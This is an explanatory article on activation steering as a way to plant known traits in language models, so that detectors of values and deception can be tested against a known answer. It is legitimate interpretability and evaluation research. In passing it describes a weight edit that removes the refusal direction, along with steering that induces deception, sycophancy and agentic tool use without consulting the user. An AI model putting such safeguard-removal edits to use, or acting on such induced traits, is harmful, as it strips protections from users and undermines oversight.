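# Planting traits in language models by activation steering, as test cases with a known answer

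## What is activation steering, and why plant a trait in a model?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal state. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Depending on the vector, the model's answers may become more flattering, for example, or more hostile. Researchers first made such interventions to study how models work, and later to control them without retraining. More recently, steering has been proposed as a way to create test cases. Several methods are meant to detect or measure a model's values, and they would be easier to check on a model whose values are already known. Planting a trait with a vector seems to provide such a model.

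### Vectors inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector, and possibly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the vector. Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only four, and the vector for the token "thanks" is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.3) after layer 10. If layer 11 computes the update (0.1, 0.4, 0.0, −0.3), the vector becomes (0.3, −0.6, 0.5, 0.0), which is the input to layer 12.

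An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

Steering adds one more vector to that total. To get a vector for politeness, the experimenter runs the model on a contrast set (paired texts with and without the trait), averages the activations for each side, and subtracts the rude average from the polite one. If the polite texts average (0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) and the rude ones (0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2), the steering vector is (0.4, 0.0, 0.8, 0.0). At a steering strength of 2, the experimenter adds twice this vector after layer 11, which turns (0.3, −0.6, 0.5, 0.0) into (1.1, −0.6, 2.1, 0.0), and every later layer works from the altered numbers. A persona vector is a steering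 vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it comes from the model's own answers under opposite instructions, one set eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations without changing them. It is usually linear, so it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe's weights are the politeness vector, the toy activation scores 0.52 before steering and 2.12 after. Researchers normally train the weights on labelled examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) name two weaknesses of this procedure in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Somebody has to supply correct labels first, and a probe that predicts the labels well may have found something that only correlates with the concept and plays no part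 in what the model does. Probes and steering vectors are both representation-based methods, meaning that they work through activations and not through the model's outputs alone.

### Concepts as directions

Both tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Moving an activation along that direction then strengthens the concept, and moving it the opposite way weakens it. An early sign of this came from Word2vec, a system that assigns vectors to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term in machine learning, and notes that the word "feature" in that formulation is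 hard to define.

The hypothesis holds often but not always. Some models place the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which makes sense because both repeat in a cycle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) counts this finding against the strict version of the hypothesis, but concludes that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in what they treat as the same representation, so it can't be confirmed or refuted as a single claim.

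*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "linear". A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the activations that have it from those that lack it. It has a consistent direction if, whenever two inputs differ only in that concept, their activations differ along the same fixed vector. A probe needs only the boundary, which can exist without a consistent direction, so a researcher can have an excellent probe for a trait but no steering vector that reliably produces it.

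However, steering does not require the hypothesis to be true of every concept. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is stable and widespread enough for adding a vector to have predictable effects. They also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering toward one can shift others.

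### The missing answer key

Anyone can check whether a model is being polite by reading what it writes. Its values are harder to check, because they are the goals and priorities that guide its choices across situations, including ones nobody has tried. Developers publish documents describing the character they are aiming for, but Lambert remarks that training is so complicated that we should expect the outcome to differ from what went in. So if a method finds that a deployed model values honesty, there is no known answer to check that finding against.

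Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a similar problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Evaluating a detector of strategic deception requires examples that are certainly deceptive and examples that are certainly honest, and they argue that the field lacks them. They start from how people infer each other's mental states. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. An observer can mostly take an animal's desires for granted (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from what it does, but with a language model the observer is unsure of both the desires and the beliefs.

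One of their examples shows how easily the labels can be wrong. A public honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President is asking about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which the test counts as a lie. But Gemini also wrote itself stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which looks much more like writing fiction than deceiving a reader.

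Smith and colleagues raise the further possibility that several different sets of beliefs and goals might predict a model's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which set it really has. This would be a worse problem for measuring values, because there would be no correct answer to check a measurement against. Their subject is deception, but values correspond to the "desires" in their scheme, so the argument applies to values with little change.

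### Four ways to build a model with a known answer

If no natural model comes with a known answer, an experimenter can try to build one that does. The aim is ground truth by construction, meaning that the experimenter knows the answer from having put it there and doesn't need to measure it. A model built for this purpose is called a testbed.

The most literal approach is to write the weights directly. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that translates short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one is a flag for whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction. One layer sets the flag, and the next averages it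 over all positions up to the current one. Because the flag's location is known, a probe that locates it anywhere else is wrong. Lindner and colleagues compared interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar object to point it at.

Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. Its features also occupy separate dimensions, whereas researchers think that trained networks commonly pack many features into fewer dimensions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones.

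Adding realism can also destroy the known answer. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model into a smaller residual stream. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each token's target position differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by training new transformers with a procedure that swaps activations between runs and penalises the network whenever the effect on the output differs from what the known circuit predicts. This produced 86 small models with more natural weights, each doing a single task. Researchers still use compiled programs as reference cases, for instance in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

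In 2026, large language models began compiling programs into network weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a network for the video game Breakout that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written number by number in a single reply. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two models independently translated the network back into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write transformers without training. The strongest agent reached 100% accuracy in all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks.

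These networks do well on tasks for which someone can write out the program. On recognising handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged about 50%, against 97% for a trained network of the same size. Mehta and colleagues' best sentiment classifier relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation. Honesty is much harder to define than a handwritten digit, and nobody has a program for it that could be compiled into a network.

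A second route is to fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on examples chosen to produce a behaviour. The result is a model organism, which Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define as a language model deliberately fine-tuned to exhibit a specific behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, the model emits a marker when it meets cues typical of a test, which lets researchers label a state that would otherwise leave no visible trace. The experimenter knows the training data and can measure the behaviour, but does not know what the training did inside the model. Smith and colleagues note that even after fine-tuning a model on documents that assert some fact, researchers still have to investigate whether the model believes it.

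Prompting needs no training. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the prompted organisms are the same model run with and without an instruction that induces a quirk. This is quick, but it has the same problem as the Secret Service agent example, since a model that follows an instruction to be cruel may only be playing a part. Smith and colleagues found that when they told Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the persona that the honesty test had assigned to it.

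The remaining method is to add a direction. The experimenter computes a steering vector for the trait, adds it at a chosen layer while the model runs, and defines the planted trait as that direction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the same logic to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on text in capital letters, injected the resulting "all caps" vector into an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Ordinarily, an experimenter cannot tell an accurate self-report from an invented one. Lindsey could mark the model's answer right or wrong because he knew which vector he had injected.

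### What the added vector offers, and two doubts

Simple steering vectors require no training run, only a set of contrasting texts and some forward passes through the model. Ostermann and colleagues stress that an experimenter can apply, adjust or remove the vector instantly, without changing the weights. The model without the vector is also the ideal control, because if it runs with the same prompt and the same random choices as the steered model, any difference in output must come from the vector.

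Researchers can also adjust the strength of steering. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered toward "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. A researcher could plant a trait at ten different strengths in an afternoon to find the faintest version a detector can pick up. Fine-tuned traits can be adjusted too, since Wang and colleagues blend an organism's weights with those of the original model in any proportion, but somebody has to train the organism first. Most importantly, the experimenter knows the exact vector, layer and strength, and so has a complete record of the intervention.

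That record may not amount to knowing the model's values, for two reasons. First, the test may be circular. In the toy example, adding the politeness vector raised the probe's score by 1.6. That increase is the strength multiplied by the vector's squared length (2 × 0.8), so it would have been the same if the vector had nothing to do with politeness. A detector built from the same contrast set as the planted trait could pass for this reason alone.

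The other doubt is that a steered trait may be unlike a trained one. A steered trait lasts only while the vector is being added, whereas a trained trait comes from changes to the model's weights. Lindsey warns that injection in his own experiments puts a model in a setting unlike any it meets in training or use, and that it is unclear how the results translate to ordinary conditions. A detector might therefore find every planted vector and still miss a value that the model learned in training.

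## How is a trait planted with a steering vector?

The experimenter starts with a written description of a trait, builds a contrast set, computes a vector from the model's activations, and decides where and how strongly to add it. The steered model then shows the trait in its answers. None of these steps is hard, but each involves choices that change the vector or its effect, and researchers make these choices differently.

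### From a description to a vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later work restates their pipeline with small variations. In Lambert's account, the experimenter begins with a trait name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A strong language model turns the description into pairs of opposite system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the target model answers under both. For each answer, the experimenter averages the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens, so every answer contributes a single vector. The persona vector for that layer is the difference between the two group averages:

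v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The experimenter then adds the vector to the activation h at that layer, at a steering strength of α:

h' = h + αv

Models sometimes don't follow the system prompt, and those answers enter the contrast set with the wrong label. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) follows Chen and colleagues in using two automated judges, one for whether an answer shows the trait and one for whether it is coherent, so that failed answers can be discarded.

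The two sides of a contrast set should differ in the trait and in as little else as possible. If all the honest examples were about programming and all the dishonest ones about medicine, the resulting vector would mix honesty with programming. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In each of their 50 honesty scenarios, the model has a role and has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts are identical except for a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect.

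The number of examples matters too. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from one draw to the next. With 200 to 500 examples, different draws gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

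The difference of means is a sensible default for a steering vector, but not always the most effective choice. The weights of a probe also give a direction for the trait, which differs from the difference of means because a good probe discounts directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between the two in three models. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions between the two steered better than either, though that advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

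### A worked example

Suppose each activation has three numbers and the contrast set for flattery has three pairs of answers. Each entry below is an average over the tokens of one answer.

| Pair | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | (3, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 3, −1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Mean | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | (2, 1, 2) |

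The steering vector is v = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

Now the model is answering a new question, and its activation at some token is h = (1, 1, 0). At a strength of 0.5, the experimenter adds (1, 0.5, 1), which gives (2, 1.5, 1). At a strength of 2, the experimenter adds (4, 2, 4), which gives (5, 3, 4).

We can measure how far each activation lies along the flattery direction by multiplying it with v entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of v. The unsteered activation scores 1, and the three flattering answers score between 2.3 and 4.7. The weaker push takes the activation to 2.5, within the range of real flattering answers. The stronger push takes it to 7, further than any flattering answer in the contrast set, so later layers receive an activation unlike those the model produces when it flatters someone unprompted.

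### Source text, layer and position

A vector also depends on which tokens the experimenter takes activations from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this in three models, on tasks that included styles, moods, refusals and mentions of particular objects. They varied only the text and the tokens from which they took activations. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. When they averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed the behaviour, without the prompt, success fell to 19.8%. Averaging over prompt and answer together, probably the closest of their conditions to the persona-vector recipe, gave 42.6%.

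Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from just before the behaviour appears. For a vector that makes a model talk about dogs, for example, they stop the text at "Mornings feel easier when I see my" and read the activation there. An activation taken after the word "dog" partly records what the model has already written, so it is less useful for making the model write the word again.

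Braun and colleagues reached a milder conclusion. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and completed answers, and no kind clearly beat the others. But they used one model and scored only its preference between two fixed answers, whereas Ye and colleagues judged free text and varied the reading position more. Braun and colleagues also found that vectors built from the same samples with different prompts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, even though they steered about equally well. This makes it harder to define a trait as a vector, because two experimenters could use equally reasonable methods for the same trait and plant nearly perpendicular directions.

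The subtraction yields a separate vector at every layer, so the choice of layer matters. The usual rule, according to Lambert, is to try the candidate layers and keep the one with the strongest steering effect. Herbster and colleagues did this in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Adding a fixed vector for compassion worked best at layer 29, and steering beyond layer 30 at high strengths made the text much less coherent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead used probe accuracy to choose the layer. It chose layer 40, in the middle of the range where its probe was most accurate, so that the remaining half of the network could act on the change.

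The experimenter also has to decide which tokens to steer. Some add the vector at every token, including those in the user's prompt, and others add it only at the tokens the model generates. Both methods usually change the activations by the same amount at every steered token. By contrast, when Heyman and Vandeputte told a small Llama model to be sycophantic, the instruction changed its activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Steering therefore affects a model more evenly across tokens than prompting does, even if the answers read alike.

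### Strength, and checking the result

Over a moderate range, a trait increases roughly linearly with steering strength. Lambert reports an experiment by Feng and colleagues with ten personality vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, measured personality scores rose almost linearly with strength. Outside that range, the relationship is no longer linear. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from utility, which a simple test of steered text would mix up. Preference is the model's inclination toward the trait, such as toward a favourable restaurant review over a hostile one. Utility is its ability to write a readable review at all. As strength increased, preference rose roughly linearly and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction.

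Their explanation is that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and the later layers only work properly on activations in or near it. A small push changes the trait and keeps the activations close to that region, but a large one moves them too far away, as the strength of 2 did in the worked example. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the same trade-off mathematically, with a "sweet spot" where the model favours the target words but does not yet put nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

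Experimenters check trait expression and coherence separately. Herbster and colleagues had a judge model score both from 0 to 100, then picked the layer, strength and token positions that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of normal answers. They also tested whole conversations, where steering with a fixed vector made the model repeat itself heavily, both within a reply and from one reply to the next. A planted trait that works in single answers may therefore be unusable in a test that needs a long conversation.

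Settings chosen by their results may suit only the prompts used to choose them, so some prompts should be kept for the final check. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed the vector on half of its 100 items and tested it on the other half. It also ran the model at a steering strength of zero as a control.

### Matching the dose

A strength of 1 means different things in different experiments. In Lambert's formula, a strength of 1 adds the raw difference of means once. Herbster and colleagues scale their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the averages of the two classes. Sadeghi and Becker use vectors of length 1 and express the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. In the worked example, adding the raw vector at a strength of 0.5 has the same effect as adding a vector of length 1 at a strength of 1.5.

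These conventions can distort comparisons. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured how large a push was needed to change whether a model refused a request. In one model, the raw vectors ranged in length from about 2.8 to 5.9, while the distance that activations had to move varied little. If the vectors had not been scaled to a common length, the longer ones would have seemed more efficient, because they needed a smaller multiplier to move activations the same distance.

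Giving all vectors the same length solves that problem, but vectors of equal length can still change the token probabilities by very different amounts. For example, a model might be choosing between two next words, "yes" and "no", each with a probability of 0.5. Its activation just before the output might consist of the two words' scores, or logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Adding (0.2, −0.2) to this activation raises the probability of "yes" to about 0.6. Adding (0.2, 0.2), which is equally long, changes nothing because only the difference between the scores matters. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models.

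Some researchers therefore match vectors by their effect on the model's predictions. They measure this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In *SteerCheck*, an audit of whether steering effects are specific to the intended concept, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) run the model with and without the vector on neutral prompts unrelated to the trait. The average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is κ. For each vector, they search for the strength c that brings κ to between 0.09 and 0.11. They don't look at any behaviour score during the search, to avoid choosing the strength that makes a preferred vector look best.

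For small pushes, they use the approximation

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information, a square table of numbers that measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in each direction of activation space. Multiplying it by v on both sides (the ᵀ means v is written as a row) gives one number, the sensitivity of the predictions to this vector. The strength is squared, so doubling it roughly quadruples the disturbance. If the model is four times as sensitive to one vector as to another, half the strength gives the same κ for the first.

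Entesari and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation for vectors added just before the output. The approximate divergence is half the variance of the changes in the words' scores, with each word weighted by its original probability. In the yes-or-no example, the first vector changes the scores by +0.2 and −0.2. The variance is 0.04, so the approximate divergence is 0.02, and the exact divergence is 0.0199. The second vector changes both scores by the same amount, so the variance and the divergence are both zero. The approximation is accurate only for small changes in the scores. If we make the first vector ten times longer, the formula gives 2.0, but the exact divergence is about 1.3.

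*FishBack* (2026) extends this measurement to vectors added at intermediate layers. It also includes a version that compares probabilities only among words unrelated to the concept, so that the intended effect of steering does not count as a side effect.

Matching on KL divergence would be useful for testbeds. Without it, a detector might find planted cruelty more easily than planted flattery only because the cruelty vector disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker matched their directions on 200 neutral sentences, but warn that equal divergence there need not mean equal disruption on an actual task. Luo and colleagues write that matched KL fixes "an operating point rather than a dose", so an experimenter who knows the effect at one value of κ still has to measure it at another.

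### Which vectors will work

Some traits are hard to steer however carefully the experimenter sets the strength. Across 36 datasets of behaviours and attitudes, Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of all test samples in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Experimenters can partly predict which traits will be hard to steer from two properties of the contrast set.

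Agreement among the pairs is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the worked example it is about 0.95. Adding a fourth pair whose difference is (−2, −1, −2), perhaps because flattery took an unusual form in that answer, halves the mean difference to (1, 0.5, 1) and lowers the agreement to about 0.46. The vector still points the same way, but it describes the pairs much less well. Braun and colleagues found that higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer samples moving the wrong way.

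The other property is how well separated the two classes are. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of v divided by the sum of the total variances within the positive and negative classes. In the original worked example, the ratio is 9 / (2.0 + 3.3), or about 1.7. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model's preference responded to steering strength. Agreement among the pairs correlated almost as strongly.

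Bhattarai and Alhanai also investigated why separation predicts success, using artificial activations with a known true direction. They mixed that direction with irrelevant ones, computed the difference of means, and compared the result with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the vector recovered the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many irrelevant directions were active. This suggests that a badly separated contrast set often produces a vector that points the wrong way. In a real model, there may also be no single correct direction to recover. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model does not represent along one straight direction.

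These measurements take almost no extra work, since the experimenter already has the activations, and they can keep the experimenter from relying on a poor vector. But they do not guarantee a usable plant. Both studies scored preferences between fixed answers, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether well-separated vectors leave free text fluent.

### Making the plant permanent

A steered trait lasts only while the experimenter adds the vector. Writing the vector into the model's parameters would let other people test the planted model like any other. Papers seem at first to disagree about whether this is possible. Xu and colleagues treat steering as a change to the model's biases, while Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, state that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights".

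A linear layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and may then add a fixed vector b, called the bias. With a bias, its output is Wz + b. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number α, to that output, giving Wz + b + αv. If the layer has a bias, the experimenter can get exactly the same output by replacing b with b + αv and leaving W unchanged.

Changing W alone cannot add the same (1, 0.5, 1) to every activation, because the matrix's contribution is zero when the input is zero and doubles when the input doubles. The edit therefore needs a bias, but many models, including Meta's Llama models, have none in the layers that write to the residual stream. The experimenter then has to add one, and the software that runs the model has to support it. *WAQS* (2026) and *MidSteer* (2026) show how to fold steering operations into a layer's parameters, and *WAQS* explicitly computes a new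 bias vector alongside the new weight matrix. Where steering follows a normalisation step that rescales activations, *WAQS* moves the change into the next linear layer.

A bias acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt. It can therefore reproduce steering applied at all positions, but not steering applied only to the model's own replies. Its strength is also fixed until someone edits the parameters again.

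Projection is different because it is a matrix operation. To remove a trait, the experimenter takes a direction d of length 1, measures how much of it each activation contains, and subtracts that amount. Glass and colleagues show that replacing a layer's output matrix W with W − ddᵀW has the same effect on everything the layer writes. Making this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream removes the direction from the stream. They edited five models this way, some only partially, to see whether later fine-tuning would undo the change. The edits lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

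Changing the minus sign to a plus and adding a multiplier a for the strength gives W + a·ddᵀW, which amplifies the direction d. Glass and colleagues used this to shorten answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. Amplification also fits into existing weights, but it can't replace the original vector, because it only multiplies the activation's existing component along d. With a multiplier of 1, an activation that scores 1 on flattery goes to 2, one that scores 0 stays at 0, and one that scores −1 goes to −2, becoming less flattering. To make the model show a trait it normally lacks, an experimenter needs the constant offset, and therefore a bias.

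## What does the experimenter know about a steered model?

"The answer" for a steered model can mean five different things, and the experimenter, who planted the trait, knows some of them much better than others. Suppose a researcher adds the flattery vector from the worked example, (2, 1, 2), at a strength of 0.5.

| What "the answer" could mean | In the flattery example | How the researcher knows it |
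|---|---|---|
| The vector and its strength | (2, 1, 2) at a strength of 0.5 | Exactly, from having chosen them |
| The shift at the steered layer | Every steered activation moves by (1, 0.5, 1) | Exactly, by multiplication |
| The change in behaviour | Answers contain more praise | By measurement |
| The name of what changed | "Flattery", and not agreement, cheerfulness or longer answers | By inference |
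| The value the model holds | The model cares about pleasing the user | By stipulation |

The experimenter knows by construction only the vector, its strength and the resulting shift in activations. A method for detecting values is supposed to report the value, so the experimenter has to infer the behaviour from the shift, name that behaviour, and infer a value from the name. Experiments have found problems with each step.

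### From an exact shift to a change in behaviour

The researcher knows the exact change to the model's activations only at the point where the vector is added. Later layers transform that change, and it can have a large effect on the answer or none. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model that worked on tasks with tools such as web search. With an "autonomy" vector added at every token, the model made 2.10 tool calls per task without consulting the user, up from 0.30. The same vector at the same strength had no measurable effect when Yap added it only to the tokens the model generated. Yap concludes that whether this model acts or asks is determined while it is still processing the prompt.

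When two vectors are added, the experimenter also knows exactly what was added, but the result is just as hard to predict. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as humour and optimism. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one suppressed the other in 67. In the remaining 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower on a 100-point scale than when each was steered alone.

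Some steering vectors do not produce the intended trait. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and kept only those that significantly changed the intended behaviour. Between 47 and 52 passed, depending on the model.

Whether steering appears to have planted a trait can also depend on how the researcher measures behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reused published vectors on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector strongly raised the models' preference for refusing on multiple-choice questions, but the models refused no more often in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score but made free-text answers more sycophantic.

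Automated judges are good enough for some traits but may fail for others. In *PERSONA* (2026), the source of the ten personality vectors described earlier, judge models from three companies agreed closely on the effect of steering. But when Luo and colleagues checked an automatic judge of factual correction against three human raters, it scored 0.56 on a measure of classification accuracy, below the 0.80 they had required, so they did not rely on it.

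### The unsteered model is not a zero point

A planted trait adds to whatever level of that trait the model had before steering. In the worked example, the unsteered activation already lies about 22% of the way from the average activation for plain answers to the average for flattering ones.

Zeng and colleagues scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two unsteered models. They called a trait "natural" if it already scored at least 70 and strong steering added no more than 10 points. This was true of 24 traits in Qwen3-8B and 29 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, including all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and curiosity. At the highest strength, steering raised those nine by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss. (gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it scored its own answers.)

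Models also show some undesirable traits before they are steered. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports trait expression of 4–34% in models before any fine-tuning or steering. In Yap's experiment, 78% of the unsteered model's tool calls were requests to the user for help, so planting autonomy largely meant suppressing a habit the model already had.

The experimenter controls only the difference between the steered and the unsteered model. A detector that finds resourcefulness in a steered model may have found a trait that was there before steering, and one that finds a little sycophancy in the unsteered control may be right.

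A test of absolute levels needs a neutral point, which the experimenter has to estimate. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to promote the trait, to suppress it, and to be neutral. It measures how far the neutral activation lies along the line between the two extremes, then uses that fraction to interpolate between a judge's scores for the extremes. If the extremes scored 10 and 90 and the neutral activation lay 22% of the way from the low extreme to the high one, the neutral score would be about 28.

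### Is the effect specific to the planted vector?

Even a clear change in behaviour might have little to do with the trait, because any large disturbance could cause it. Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to test this. In their main audit, they used a difference-of-means vector to steer Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. On 128 questions, they measured how strongly the model preferred a fixed non-sycophantic answer to a fixed sycophantic one. The vector raised this preference by an average of 4.23.

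They compared it with 960 other vectors, 320 of each of three kinds:

- Isotropic vectors point in random directions.
- Subspace vectors are random combinations of the eight main directions along which the activations vary.
- Sign-randomized vectors come from the original contrast set, but a coin flip for each pair decides whether to swap its two sides before averaging.

Luo and colleagues matched all the vectors on KL divergence, as described earlier. For small pushes, we can work out what this leaves to compare. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour score, meaning the direction in activation space in which the score rises fastest. A vector v at strength c then changes the score by about c·vᵀg. Since κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv, fixing κ also fixes c, and the change in score becomes

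Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv)

With κ the same for all vectors, the effect depends on how much a vector moves the behaviour per unit of general disturbance.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat the original | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

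The original vector's average effect passed the test against the isotropic and subspace vectors but failed against the sign-randomized ones. Four of the 320 sign-randomized vectors did better, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01. The labels in the contrast set seem to have hardly mattered, because shuffling them produced vectors that were nearly as good.

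But shuffling the labels does not remove the original direction. The three pairs in the flattery example have the differences (3, 1, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2). If the coin flips swap only the second pair, the average becomes (4, 3, 2)/3, which has a cosine of 0.93 with the original vector. Swapping only the first pair gives a cosine of 0.75, and swapping only the third gives 0.78. The other combinations give the same vectors reversed, so none of the eight results is close to perpendicular to the original.

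With 128 pairs, the differences mostly cancel and leave a short vector. But matching the disturbance scales this vector back up, including the part that lies along the original direction. The problem depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference, so adding more pairs does not solve it. Luo and colleagues checked 21 combinations of contrast set and layer in two series of Qwen models and found substantial alignment in all of them.

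The four vectors that outperformed the original were near-copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues still record a failure because they had fixed the test in advance, but they conclude that the result does not show that a vector unrelated to sycophancy would work equally well. They recommend publishing the cosines alongside any comparison of this kind.

Comparing effect with cosine across all 960 vectors is more informative. The table shows averages for groups of vectors, with the original vector in the last row.

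| Cosine with the original vector | Effect | Share of the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 4.23 | 100% |

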